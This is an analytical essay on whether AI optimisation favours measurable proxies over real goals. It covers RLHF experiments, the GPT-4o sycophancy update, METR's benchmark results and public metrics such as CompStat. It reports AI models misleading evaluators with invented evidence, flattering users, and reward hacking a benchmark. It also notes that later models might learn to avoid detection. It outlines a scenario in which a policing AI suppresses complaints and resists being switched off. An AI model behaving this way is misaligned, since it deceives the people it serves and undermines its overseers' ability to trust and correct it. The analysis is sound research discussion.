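The mathematics scores are percentages of correct answers, and the conversation score is the percentage of comparisons the model won against a reference model. Conversation practice improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did, except on the hardest problems. This counts against a simple version of the premise, that only checkable work makes rapid progress. Mathematics practice also improved conversation, but to less than half the score reached by training with the reward model, and a model trained with a similar checker on 46 times as many prompts did no better. Apparently developers can't rely on checkable tasks alone to produce good open-ended work.

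Another AI model decided which conversations in the experiment were better, so the last column records only that model's approval. More generally, work that people can rate within minutes is still fairly easy to measure. Christiano's hard-to-measure goals, such as helping Bob work out how to vote, include results that no rater could see at the time. Experiments on checked and judged answers therefore test his premise only indirectly.

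### Evidence on the rate of progress

Programming offers a useful comparison because people can score the same work in two ways. Automatic tests show whether a change to a program does what the tests require. The program's maintainers also care whether the change is readable, fits the rest of the code and leaves other features working.

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes while attempting tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR expressed every model's result as a share of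 that figure.

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. The premise depends on this second result, which METR considers weak. When METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the automatic score.

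METR's *Research Update* (2025) had already found a gap between passing automatic tests and producing usable code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 real tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. They estimated that the four needed 26 minutes of further work on average. METR suggested that training on automatic scores might favour tasks that can be scored automatically. But it also saw the model make decent progress on documentation and code quality, and thought that such work might be lagging behind while improving at a similar pace.

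Research is a harder test, because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

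The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented the weak negative results as findings. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. This is early evidence, because there were only two papers and the graders knew that AI had done the work. It also covers only one point in time, so it can't show how quickly agents are improving at research.

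Machine learning may continue to favour what can be measured, partly because developers choose where to apply their methods. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveys 55 loops, across 22 fields, in which AI systems improve themselves automatically. The loops appear where answers are easy to verify, whether or not models are already most capable in those fields. Fields where answers are harder to verify have fewer loops and so benefit less from them.

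Other researchers find broad gains in work that can't be checked automatically. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used workers' ratings of AI output on thousands of tasks from the labour market. Across all models in the data, 60% of results were at least minimally sufficient and 27% were superior. For tasks that take people between five minutes and 24 hours, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), OpenAI models answered 615 open-ended business questions. The average score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 87.2% for GPT-5.4, and the share of fully complete answers rose from 13.2% to 47.6%.

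In software, it seems well established that AI does better on work a program can check than on work people must judge, but there is little evidence that the gap is growing. The broad gains in judged work make it implausible that AI will stall wherever a program can't check the answer. However, most of those gains are in people's ratings, which training can raise without improving the work.

### Human approval as a proxy

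People rate an answer by how good it looks in the time they have to read it. Long, confident or flattering answers can look better than they are. If people tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, their ratings will favour answers that contain it, and so will a reward model trained on those ratings.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training would teach models to exploit such blind spots. They used two tasks with known right answers so that they could check people's verdicts. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

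For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other on users' general preferences between pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena, a public website. For the programs, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people checked programs mainly by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

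They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
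|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, so the extra approval from evaluators was almost entirely undeserved. After training, the question-answering models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read and still passed the tests evaluators thought to write.

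Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they had not become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes in each setting, which means the result was not due to a few gullible people. The researchers traced the damage to the flawed score by training models on true correctness instead. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

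The experiment used models of about 7 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards, and evaluators working under time pressure. Evaluators with a free afternoon would have caught many of the errors, but many officials and managers have closer to ten minutes. The experiment shows that standard training can make a model better at winning approval without making it better at the task, even though nobody designed it to mislead. It doesn't show how often this happens in commercial products.

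### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related failure soon occurred in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they seemed to want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

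OpenAI had combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

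The model then did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial where a small number of users appeared to like the new version. No evaluation at that stage measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

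By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the metrics looked good.

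The trial could not reveal the problem because its measure, like the new training signal, recorded whether users liked the answers. An independent check has to be sensitive to something the training score ignores, as the testers apparently were. OpenAI had strong reasons to care, but it chose the metrics over its experts' judgement. It then noticed its mistake within three days of release and repaired the damage quickly, because the flattery was obvious and the old model was still available.

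### A benchmark that depends on how cheating counts

Charm is less likely to influence automatic checks than people, but a capable model can pass the checks without doing the task. This is called *reward hacking*, and in June 2026 it left METR unable to say how capable a new model was.

METR summarises a model's ability with its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. The model's measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

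| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Each rule has a defect. Counting the attempts as failures may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, and instead used other benchmark results that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

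Here the model's own behaviour made the measurement unreliable, even though tasks with automatic tests are supposed to be the easy case, where developers know what they are getting. Some of the apparent progress on checkable work may therefore be progress in passing checks, which would mean that machine learning favours measurable goals less than the scores suggest. The scores would still improve just as much, and organisations that buy and sell AI systems often have little other evidence to judge them by.

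### Dantzig's diet

At the end of the 2010s, an early critic of Christiano's argument drew a more reassuring lesson from the history of computing. In the late 1940s, the American mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best combination of quantities when the costs and limits are all linear. He later used it to plan his own meals. He prepared the data carefully and told his wife to feed him whatever was in the computer's diet. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next one included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a sensible diet himself.

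The critic thought that people usually try a new method on everything, find out where it gives silly answers and stop using it there. Computers made calculation much easier, yet people still cared about love, honour and justice, which no machine could compute. The critic saw no reason why machine learning should be different.

One reply is that Christiano's scenario requires AI to run most of an economy, which no earlier technology has done. Another is that Dantzig's computer only gave advice. He could read the menu and refuse it, so he could explore the method with almost no risk. A system that acts by itself can cause harm before anyone has looked at its plan.

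Dantzig's failure was also unusually easy to notice, since anyone could see that a diet shouldn't include 500 gallons of vinegar. If the computer had prescribed tasty, cheap meals that lacked some nutrient, and the harm had taken 20 years to appear, he would probably have eaten them and recommended the method. The GPT-4o update also failed in an obvious way, because millions of people could recognise the flattery. The errors of the trained models in Wen and colleagues' experiment were more like the missing nutrient, because they became harder to spot as the models' ratings rose. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, but said that it might worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might only have learned to avoid detection.

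The same critic saw no sign that Christiano's scenario was unfolding, although machine learning was already in wide use. Defenders replied that AI then had very little economic influence. Researchers have since clearly documented the mechanism, at least in language models. The cases above involve wrong verdicts, a week of flattery and a confused benchmark. These problems are much smaller than a society losing what it values, and the claim of lasting social damage needs evidence from institutions.

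The critic also objected that difficulty of measurement is only one of many things that might limit machine learning. Around 2019, deep learning also needed huge datasets and was poor at reasoning about causes. A country's GDP, for example, is easy to measure but provides at most a few hundred yearly figures to learn from. One could equally predict that AI would favour microeconomics, which has abundant data, over macroeconomics, and then tell a worrying story about that.

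Someone who accepts the premise can answer that these other limits seem likely to fade as methods improve, whereas a method that selects for good results will always need a way to recognise them. This seems right, but it gives no reason to think that measurement causes more harm than the other limits in the meantime. Data and feedback are also often scarce together. For example, a city changes its policing strategy only every few years, so it has few examples to learn from, and the results of each change are unclear.

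### Vague instructions

Language models raise a difficulty that the original argument didn't anticipate. Someone can now type "help me think through whether to support this candidate" and receive a thoughtful reply without first turning the request into a number. During its early training, a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains a great deal about what people mean and value. If a model can apply that knowledge to a request, the lack of a metric may not matter much. The results on business questions and labour-market tasks support this view, as does Yin and colleagues' finding that skills carry over between checked and judged work.

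This is probably the best reason to doubt that AI helps only with measurable goals, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that AI helps more with them than with others. A model may understand a vague request perfectly and still answer in the way that checkers and raters rewarded during training. GPT-4o presumably understood what its users were asking when it flattered them. It is also harder to infer good intentions from a good start when a task is long. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study understood the research questions and proposed directions close to those of the human authors, but then ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

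In all the tests that show models handling vague tasks well, somebody grades the work soon afterwards. Ngo and Christiano disagreed about whether the same models serve people equally well when nobody can grade the result for years, and these tests can't settle that disagreement.

AI could also make some hard-to-measure goals measurable. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) point out that it turns things nobody used to record systematically into data. For example, a model could read every complaint to a police force and pick out those that describe crimes missing from the official count. In their theoretical model, this doesn't solve the problem. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time, so the amount of work that machines can do grows faster than the amount that people can afford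 to check. They call the difference the *measurability gap*. Their conclusion depends on their assumptions about human checkers, and it would change if AI could make checking much cheaper.

### Helping people judge

Researchers call the attempt to do this *scalable oversight*. One method is critique, in which a second model lists the faults in an answer before a person judges it. Another is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Both methods rely on faults often being easier to confirm than to find. An evaluator with three minutes and a long passage may never find the sentence that refutes an answer, but can quickly check it once an opposing model has quoted it. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024) suggests that skill in argument can help the judge when both models have it.

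Kirgis and colleagues' experiment provides unplanned evidence that AI critics can recognise poor research even when AI agents can't produce good research. The researchers had instructed the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, one agent's own helper model never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents made little use of this criticism. They usually added caveats to their existing findings and carried on in the same direction, whereas a person with the same reviews might have stopped the project on the second day.

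These critics were judging work that had not been optimised to satisfy them. If developers use a critic's verdict as a training score, the verdict becomes another proxy, and a model may learn to produce faults that the critic misses. METR regards it as an important open question how well AI judges can replace automatic checks in training on messier tasks. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems that check each other can create false confidence, because they may share the same blind spots. Two models trained on similar text and similar human ratings could both accept the same bad argument.

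Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers had tested most of these methods without including the kind of subtle, misleading errors that RLHF had produced in their study. The omission matters because a method that works on other errors can fail on these. Wen and colleagues adapted a technique for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF.

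A fair test of debate or critique therefore needs models that have already learned to get wrong answers approved. It also needs questions with known answers, so that researchers can check whether the method improves people's verdicts. They can build such tests for reading passages and for programs. But nobody has an answer key for whether a piece of advice will bring about the society that Bob wants, so anyone who relies on debate or critique to judge such advice is trusting that success on questions with known answers will carry over.

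## Policing, health care and other public metrics

Governments were paying for work they couldn't fully measure long before anyone trained a language model. Police forces and hospitals can come to optimise for their metrics even without a training procedure that adjusts them towards a score, because managers use the figures to decide which staff to reward, promote and dismiss.

### Rewards for measured work

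In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the multitask model, the standard account of how rewards for measured performance go wrong. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time and attention, a stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

Suppose a detective divides her spare hours between solving cases, which her force counts, and supporting victims, which it doesn't. In a simple version of the model, she chooses x hours on cases and y hours with victims to make this sum as large as possible:

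3x + 3y + bx − (x² + y² + xy)/2

The 3s represent how much she cares about each task, b is the bonus for each hour spent on cases, and the last term is the strain of the work. Because of the xy in that term, time spent on one task makes the other more tiring.

| Bonus (b) | Hours on cases | Hours with victims | Value if both tasks matter equally | Value if an hour with victims matters three times as much |
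|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The bonus makes her work longer, but for every two hours she adds to her cases, she spends one hour less with victims. If an hour with a victim is worth more than two hours on a case, any bonus reduces the value of her work, and the force should pay her a flat salary. An employer can use the multitask model to decide how strongly to reward an incomplete proxy, whereas the neglect theorem described what happens when an optimiser pursues such a proxy to the limit.

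Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, writes that such models usually conclude that the less well a measure reflects the goal, the weaker the rewards based on it should be. Economists developed the models partly to explain why so many employers pay flat wages, and they often assume that firms with harmful pay schemes will lose business to firms with better ones. Braganza objects that a whole social system has no obvious competitor to discipline it. For example, residents who dislike how their city rewards its police can't easily hire a different force.

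### Competition on a proxy

An institution can also become more focused on its metric without anyone changing how they work. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes an example from American schools, where teachers and principals in several states altered pupils' test scores. An honest teacher who takes over a class with inflated scores will seem to have made her pupils worse, and may lose her job. If schools keep dismissing such teachers, cheats will make up a growing share of those who remain.

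Braganza built a simulation that combines this kind of selection with the individual choices in the multitask model. It contains 100 agents, who could stand for scientists, teachers or hospitals. Each has a working practice, which the model represents as a direction. An angle θ of 0° means that the agent works purely for the proxy, and the goal lies at another angle, γ. An agent who makes an effort e produces

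- e × cos θ of the proxy
- e × cos(γ − θ) of the goal.

In the main runs, the angle γ between the proxy and the goal is 45°. An agent who puts an effort of 10 entirely into the proxy scores 10 and contributes 7.1 to the goal. An agent who puts the same effort entirely into the goal contributes 10 but ranks lower, because it scores 7.1. If γ were 90°, working only for the proxy would contribute nothing to the goal, and at wider angles it would do harm.

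The intensity of competition, c, is the share of agents who count as losers in each round. When c is 0.9, only the top 10% are safe. Agents adjust their effort after seeing everyone else's scores. They dislike being below the threshold more than twice as strongly as they like being above it, and talented agents find effort easier. Agents may also care about the goal for its own sake. Each loser then has a 10% chance of being replaced by a newcomer, who copies the practice of a randomly chosen winner with a small random change.

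Braganza first ran the model for 100 rounds with agents who didn't care about the goal. Their average contribution to it was highest when competition (c) was about 0.6. With less competition, agents made less effort, and the system was worse at keeping talented ones. With more competition, agents whose practices served the goal fell so far behind that they stopped trying or lost their places. Some talented agents counted as losers even though they contributed more to the goal than many of the winners.

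In longer runs, agents who didn't care about the goal evolved towards pursuing only the proxy, as in an earlier model of scientific publishing by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath. When agents did care about the goal, the drift stopped short of that point, and the best level of competition was lower.

A police chief can't use the figure of 0.6, because it comes from invented agents and depends on the model's settings. The more useful result is that pressure can first help and then do harm across a whole system of competitors, as it did when the school rewarded one teacher for examined topics. The model also gives some weight to professional commitment, which no metric records. But it assumes that the agents know the goal and agree on it, and public servants often don't.

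### Police and hospital records

New York's police department introduced CompStat in 1994. The department compiled crime statistics for each precinct, and senior officers questioned local commanders about their figures at regular meetings. The system tracked reported crime and police activity, and according to Clarke, the results influenced officers' promotion and pay. Officers could improve both numbers without preventing any crime. They lowered reported crime by leaving offences out of the records or recording them as less serious, and they raised activity by targeting people of the same race and age as those who had been committing crimes.

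The distortion became public largely because officers talked about it. Adrian Schoolcraft, who worked in a Brooklyn precinct, secretly recorded his supervisors, and a newspaper published extracts in 2010. The department's own investigators later confirmed that the precinct had downgraded crimes or failed to record them.

It is harder to establish how much of New York's fall in crime was real. Clarke repeats a claim that in one year reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. His source is a podcast, and the 40% figure is the officers' impression rather than a count. The claim also implies that the police missed a surprisingly large share of crimes. If they had recorded every crime at the start, then for every 100 original crimes there would now be 60, of which they recorded only 20 and missed two in every three.

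The criminologist Franklin Zimring, in *The City That Became Safe* (2011), compared New York police figures with records that the police didn't control, such as death records for murders and insurance claims for stolen cars. He found broadly similar falls in both, which means much of the decline in those crimes must have been real. For minor assaults and thefts, it is much less certain how much of the decline was real, because the police's own records are often the main evidence.

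Even if crime really fell, that doesn't show CompStat caused the fall, since the city introduced many other measures at about the same time. Clarke thinks it plausible that the pressure on officers left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been, but his evidence doesn't establish this. CompStat does show that an institution can distort its own records for years while a genuine improvement makes the distortion harder to see.

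A patient survey provided a better independent check on hospital figures in England. In the 2000s the government set targets for hospitals, including one for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky, citing an earlier case study, report that official figures showed 90% of patients were seen in less than four hours. When researchers surveyed patients, only 69% said they had been seen in that time.

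Patients can misremember how long they waited, but the hospitals' behaviour suggests the gap is probably real. Some left patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and classed them as beds. Others cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency department. That probably did get emergency patients seen sooner, but it was worse for people whose operations didn't count towards the target.

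### Cost as a measure of need

A model can measure the wrong thing even when nobody has falsified its data. Thomas and Uminsky describe a 2017 study in which Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer looked at which details in patients' medical records best predicted a future stroke. Several made no medical sense, including accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The model was mostly identifying people who used health care a lot. A stroke appears in the records only if the patient sees a doctor, gets the right tests and receives the billing code for it, so people with good access to care seemed to have more strokes.

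In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a commercial algorithm that American health systems were using to choose patients for extra-care programmes. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

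Suppose a programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, and each chronic illness adds $2,500 to the cost of a white patient but $2,000 to that of a Black patient. A white patient would qualify with four illnesses, but a Black patient would need five. This would happen even if the cost predictions were perfectly accurate for both groups.

Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in the records of a large hospital. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The researchers then worked with the developer to try an algorithm that predicted a combination of cost and health, and most of the disparity disappeared.

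The developer had chosen a convenient proxy that was wrong from the start. Nobody had gamed it, and no powerful optimiser had pushed it to an extreme. The case therefore offers little evidence that the loss grows as AI improves, but it is strong evidence that an institution can use a faulty proxy on a large scale without noticing. It also shows that such a proxy can be fairly easy to fix when someone has a better measure. The hospital's records already contained information about patients' health, and the researchers only had to compare it with the scores.

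A model's accuracy can hide the harm it does. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses medical models that predict how patients will fare. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die soon even with aggressive treatment, so doctors withhold it. Some of those patients might have lived with the treatment, but when they die without it, the model appears to have been right. The paper concludes that people who develop and monitor such models should pay less attention to predictive performance and more to changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes.

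### The reported-crime scenario

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) extends the pattern to a future police force. Developers train AI systems to minimise reported crime, and reported crime falls because the systems make better and faster decisions than people. The force comes to depend on the systems and spends less on training people for the same jobs, so returning the decisions to people seems unaffordable.

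The systems then grow more capable and keep reported crime falling by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Eventually they influence how people see the world, perhaps through very persuasive media or education. They may also resist being switched off, because reported crime would rise if people regained control.

| Step in the scenario | Nearest precedent | Status |
|---|---|---|
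| A force hands decisions to AI trained to lower reported crime | Software that forecasts where crimes will occur | Partial precedent |
| Reported crime falls and policing seems to improve | CompStat | Precedent without AI |
| The force can no longer manage without the systems | Other technologies that people came to rely on | Conjecture in policing |
| The systems hide failures and suppress complaints | Officers under CompStat; language models that learned to win approval for wrong answers | Precedent among people, and for AI in experiments |
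| The systems shape what the public believes about crime | None in policing | Conjecture |
| The systems resist people who try to replace them | None in policing | Conjecture |

Clarke and Whittlestone say that predictive policing already fails in this way on a smaller scale, because its algorithms minimise reported crime rather than actual crime. Their only source is a podcast episode, and the comparison is loose. Software that forecasts burglaries can inherit every flaw in the records it learned from, but nobody rewards it when fewer people report burglaries.

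Suppression could nevertheless begin with something simpler than deceit. A police force might let an AI system redesign its online form for reporting crime, and score each version by how few crimes people report in the following month. Longer and more confusing forms would score best, because some victims would give up halfway. The system could discover this by trial and error, without understanding victims or crime.

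It is much more speculative to suppose that such a system would shape public opinion than that it would suppress complaints. Clarke's earlier post gives the example of an AI police service that tries to minimise complaints before the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, since this works quickly. It would have no reason to run a long advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless, because the benefit would come after the day had ended. A campaign would be worthwhile only if the system had longer-term aims and some influence outside the police force.

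The scenario also requires the police force to keep judging its systems by reported crime. Clarke and Whittlestone accept that training on actual crime would prevent the failure, but say that nobody yet has a method for training AI to pursue such complex objectives reliably. Even without such a method, a city could measure actual crime more closely by regularly asking a random sample of residents whether anyone had robbed or assaulted them, including crimes they never reported. To appear successful, a system would then have to influence the survey as well as the records, and a confusing reporting form is less likely to affect survey answers.

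### The human practice that an algorithm replaces

Clarke's 2020 post cites predictive policing as an example of how a bad proxy stays in use. He writes that American police departments keep using algorithms biased against people of colour because they are cheap and help departments meet their crime targets. A police chief who recognised the problem might do nothing, since fixing it would probably raise reported crime and damage the chief's career.

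Rohin Shah questioned the example in the comments, asking whether people who thought it through would really prefer higher crime, higher costs and human bias to lower crime, lower costs and algorithmic bias. He said he knew very little about the size of the effects and the answer might be obvious to someone who had studied them. Clarke conceded that he hadn't considered this possibility. He added that a fair comparison should include the chance that adopting the algorithm would entrench it, or encourage others like it, until more capable systems made the same flaw more harmful.

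Shah's test is the right one for deciding whether to use a particular algorithm today. Officers under CompStat falsified records without help from software, and an algorithm that inherits some of their errors could still be an improvement. But anyone applying the test needs a measure that neither the officers nor the algorithm can easily distort. If they rely on reported crime, they may choose whichever option suppresses more reports.

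Passing the test is also weak evidence that a system will remain safe. Clarke and Whittlestone's scenario begins with AI making better decisions than people, and the danger comes from capabilities the system acquires after the force has adopted it. A city would need to repeat the comparison as the system changed, and keep enough experienced officers to be able to police without it.

Clarke and Shah also disagreed about how easily people could catch an AI system interfering with its own measurements. Clarke argued that human institutions are at least partly open to inspection, which is how people eventually caught the officers who manipulated CompStat. Shah answered that machine-learning systems are far easier to inspect than humans, so replacing individual people with them would not necessarily make an institution more opaque. He accepted that a single system replacing a whole institution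 would probably be harder to understand than the institution. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that people can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but will find it harder to learn why Facebook's algorithm showed a particular post.

The CompStat case suggests that officers' motives also matter. Schoolcraft could expose his precinct because he heard what his supervisors said and objected to it. In Braganza's simulation, too, the drift towards the proxy stops only when agents care about the goal. A force that replaced its officers with systems trained purely on reported crime would lose this restraint. If AI systems communicate in ordinary language and behave in vaguely human-like ways, as Shah expected, they might leave a fuller record of their decisions than officers do, but someone would still have to read it and have a reason to act.

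### Several metrics and outside checks

Thomas and Uminsky recommend that institutions keep using metrics, but use several at once, combine them with qualitative accounts, and involve a range of people in designing them, especially those the metrics will affect most. One of their examples is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. Another is the Japanese company SoftBank, which set performance measures for three time horizons.

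Several metrics are harder to game than one. A hospital that cancels operations to shorten emergency waits will look worse if the government also publishes waiting times for operations. Thomas and Uminsky warn against combining the measures into a single score, but this advice is hard to follow when someone has to choose which hospital gets more money. Braganza argues that any such choice requires a ranking on one scale. He defines the proxy as whatever combination of figures and judgements decides who wins, so adding measures improves the proxy, but hospitals still compete on it. Their staff will also still neglect anything the measures don't cover.

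*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses other ways to make gaming harder, including secrecy, randomisation and choosing the exact measure only after the work is done. Random checks would have suited CompStat. Suppose a precinct files 1,000 crime reports and wrongly downgrades 100 of them. Inspectors who pick 50 reports at random and phone the victims have a better than 99% chance of including at least one downgraded case. If the precinct downgraded only 10, the chance would fall to about 40%, so the check works best against the large distortions that matter most. It would miss cases where officers turn victims away before writing a report, so a survey of the public is also necessary.

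Qualitative accounts can reveal a problem before anyone has thought to measure it. Patients lying in hallways knew something was wrong regardless of the waiting-time figures. But such accounts are slow to collect and hard to compare, and officials under pressure can dismiss them as anecdotes. OpenAI similarly set aside its testers' unease when it released its flattering update.

In an outside audit, the figures are checked by people whose careers don't depend on them. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues argue that policies on algorithms have neglected a lesson from other fields, that third parties need the means to take part effectively. Auditors of AI systems often lack those means. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists cost, companies' unwillingness to be audited, and incomplete access to the system among the main obstacles, and adds that few companies commit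 to carrying out the recommendations.

The scope of an audit matters as much as access. According to *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, a paper on hiring algorithms, developers often decide in advance which concerns an audit will cover, and most audits measure only performance across legally protected groups such as race and gender. An audit that measured only how well the health algorithm predicted cost would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

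Even a well-designed audit usually comes late. *Foundations for fairness in digital health apps* points out that audits take place after developers have made early choices, which may include what to predict. With a hospital algorithm, some patients may miss care they needed because of the delay, but the developer can still train a new version. A police force that has closed its training college and handed its patrols to an AI system will find it much harder to act on an auditor's report.

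## Firms run by AI for profit

Profit is a better proxy than reported crime because customers can usually leave a firm that serves them badly, while residents are usually stuck with a bad police force. A firm that makes something people want at a lower cost than its rivals earns more money, without anyone having to measure well-being.

### When profit tracks value

Profit tracks value to people if buyers know what they are getting, rivals compete for those buyers, and the firm pays for any harm it does to others. Suppose a company sells a water filter that costs $60 to make and is worth $100 to a household. Rivals sell an identical filter for $65, so the company charges $65 and earns $5 on each one. It then looks for a way to earn $14 on each.

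| What the company does | Price | Profit | Household's gain | Effect on others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | $65 | $5 | $35 | 0 | $40 |
| Improves the filter at no extra cost, so that it is worth $110 | $74 | $14 | $36 | 0 | $50 |
| Convinces buyers that the old filter is worth $110 | $74 | $14 | $26 | 0 | $40 |
| Raises its price together with its rivals | $74 | $14 | $26 | 0 | $40 |
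| Saves $9 by dumping waste in a river | $65 | $14 | $35 | −$30 | $19 |

All four changes add $9 to the company's profit, but only the better filter leaves people better off overall. An AI system searching for extra profit might find more ways than a person would to improve the filter, but also more ways to mislead buyers, avoid competition and pass costs to strangers. People gain from the search only if buyers, rivals and the law keep those other methods from being profitable.

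The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should pursue only profit. In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales disagreed. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts, they pointed out that no government can make companies pay for all the harm they cause, and that harm can be cheaper to avoid than to undo. For example, leaving coal unburned costs less than removing its pollution from the air.

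Christiano expected automated firms to exploit all these gaps by manipulating customers and, eventually, through regulatory capture, extortion and theft. The best evidence so far concerns competition, because economists can calculate the competitive price in a simulated market and compare it with the prices the machines set.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Two sellers can keep prices high without any agreement if each has a reason not to undercut the other. Suppose each earns $10 a day while both charge a high price. If one cuts its price, it takes customers from the other and earns $16 that day. If the other then responds with three days of low prices, during which both earn $4 a day, the first seller earns $28 over the four days instead of $40. Antitrust law typically targets explicit agreements between competitors, which these sellers have not made.

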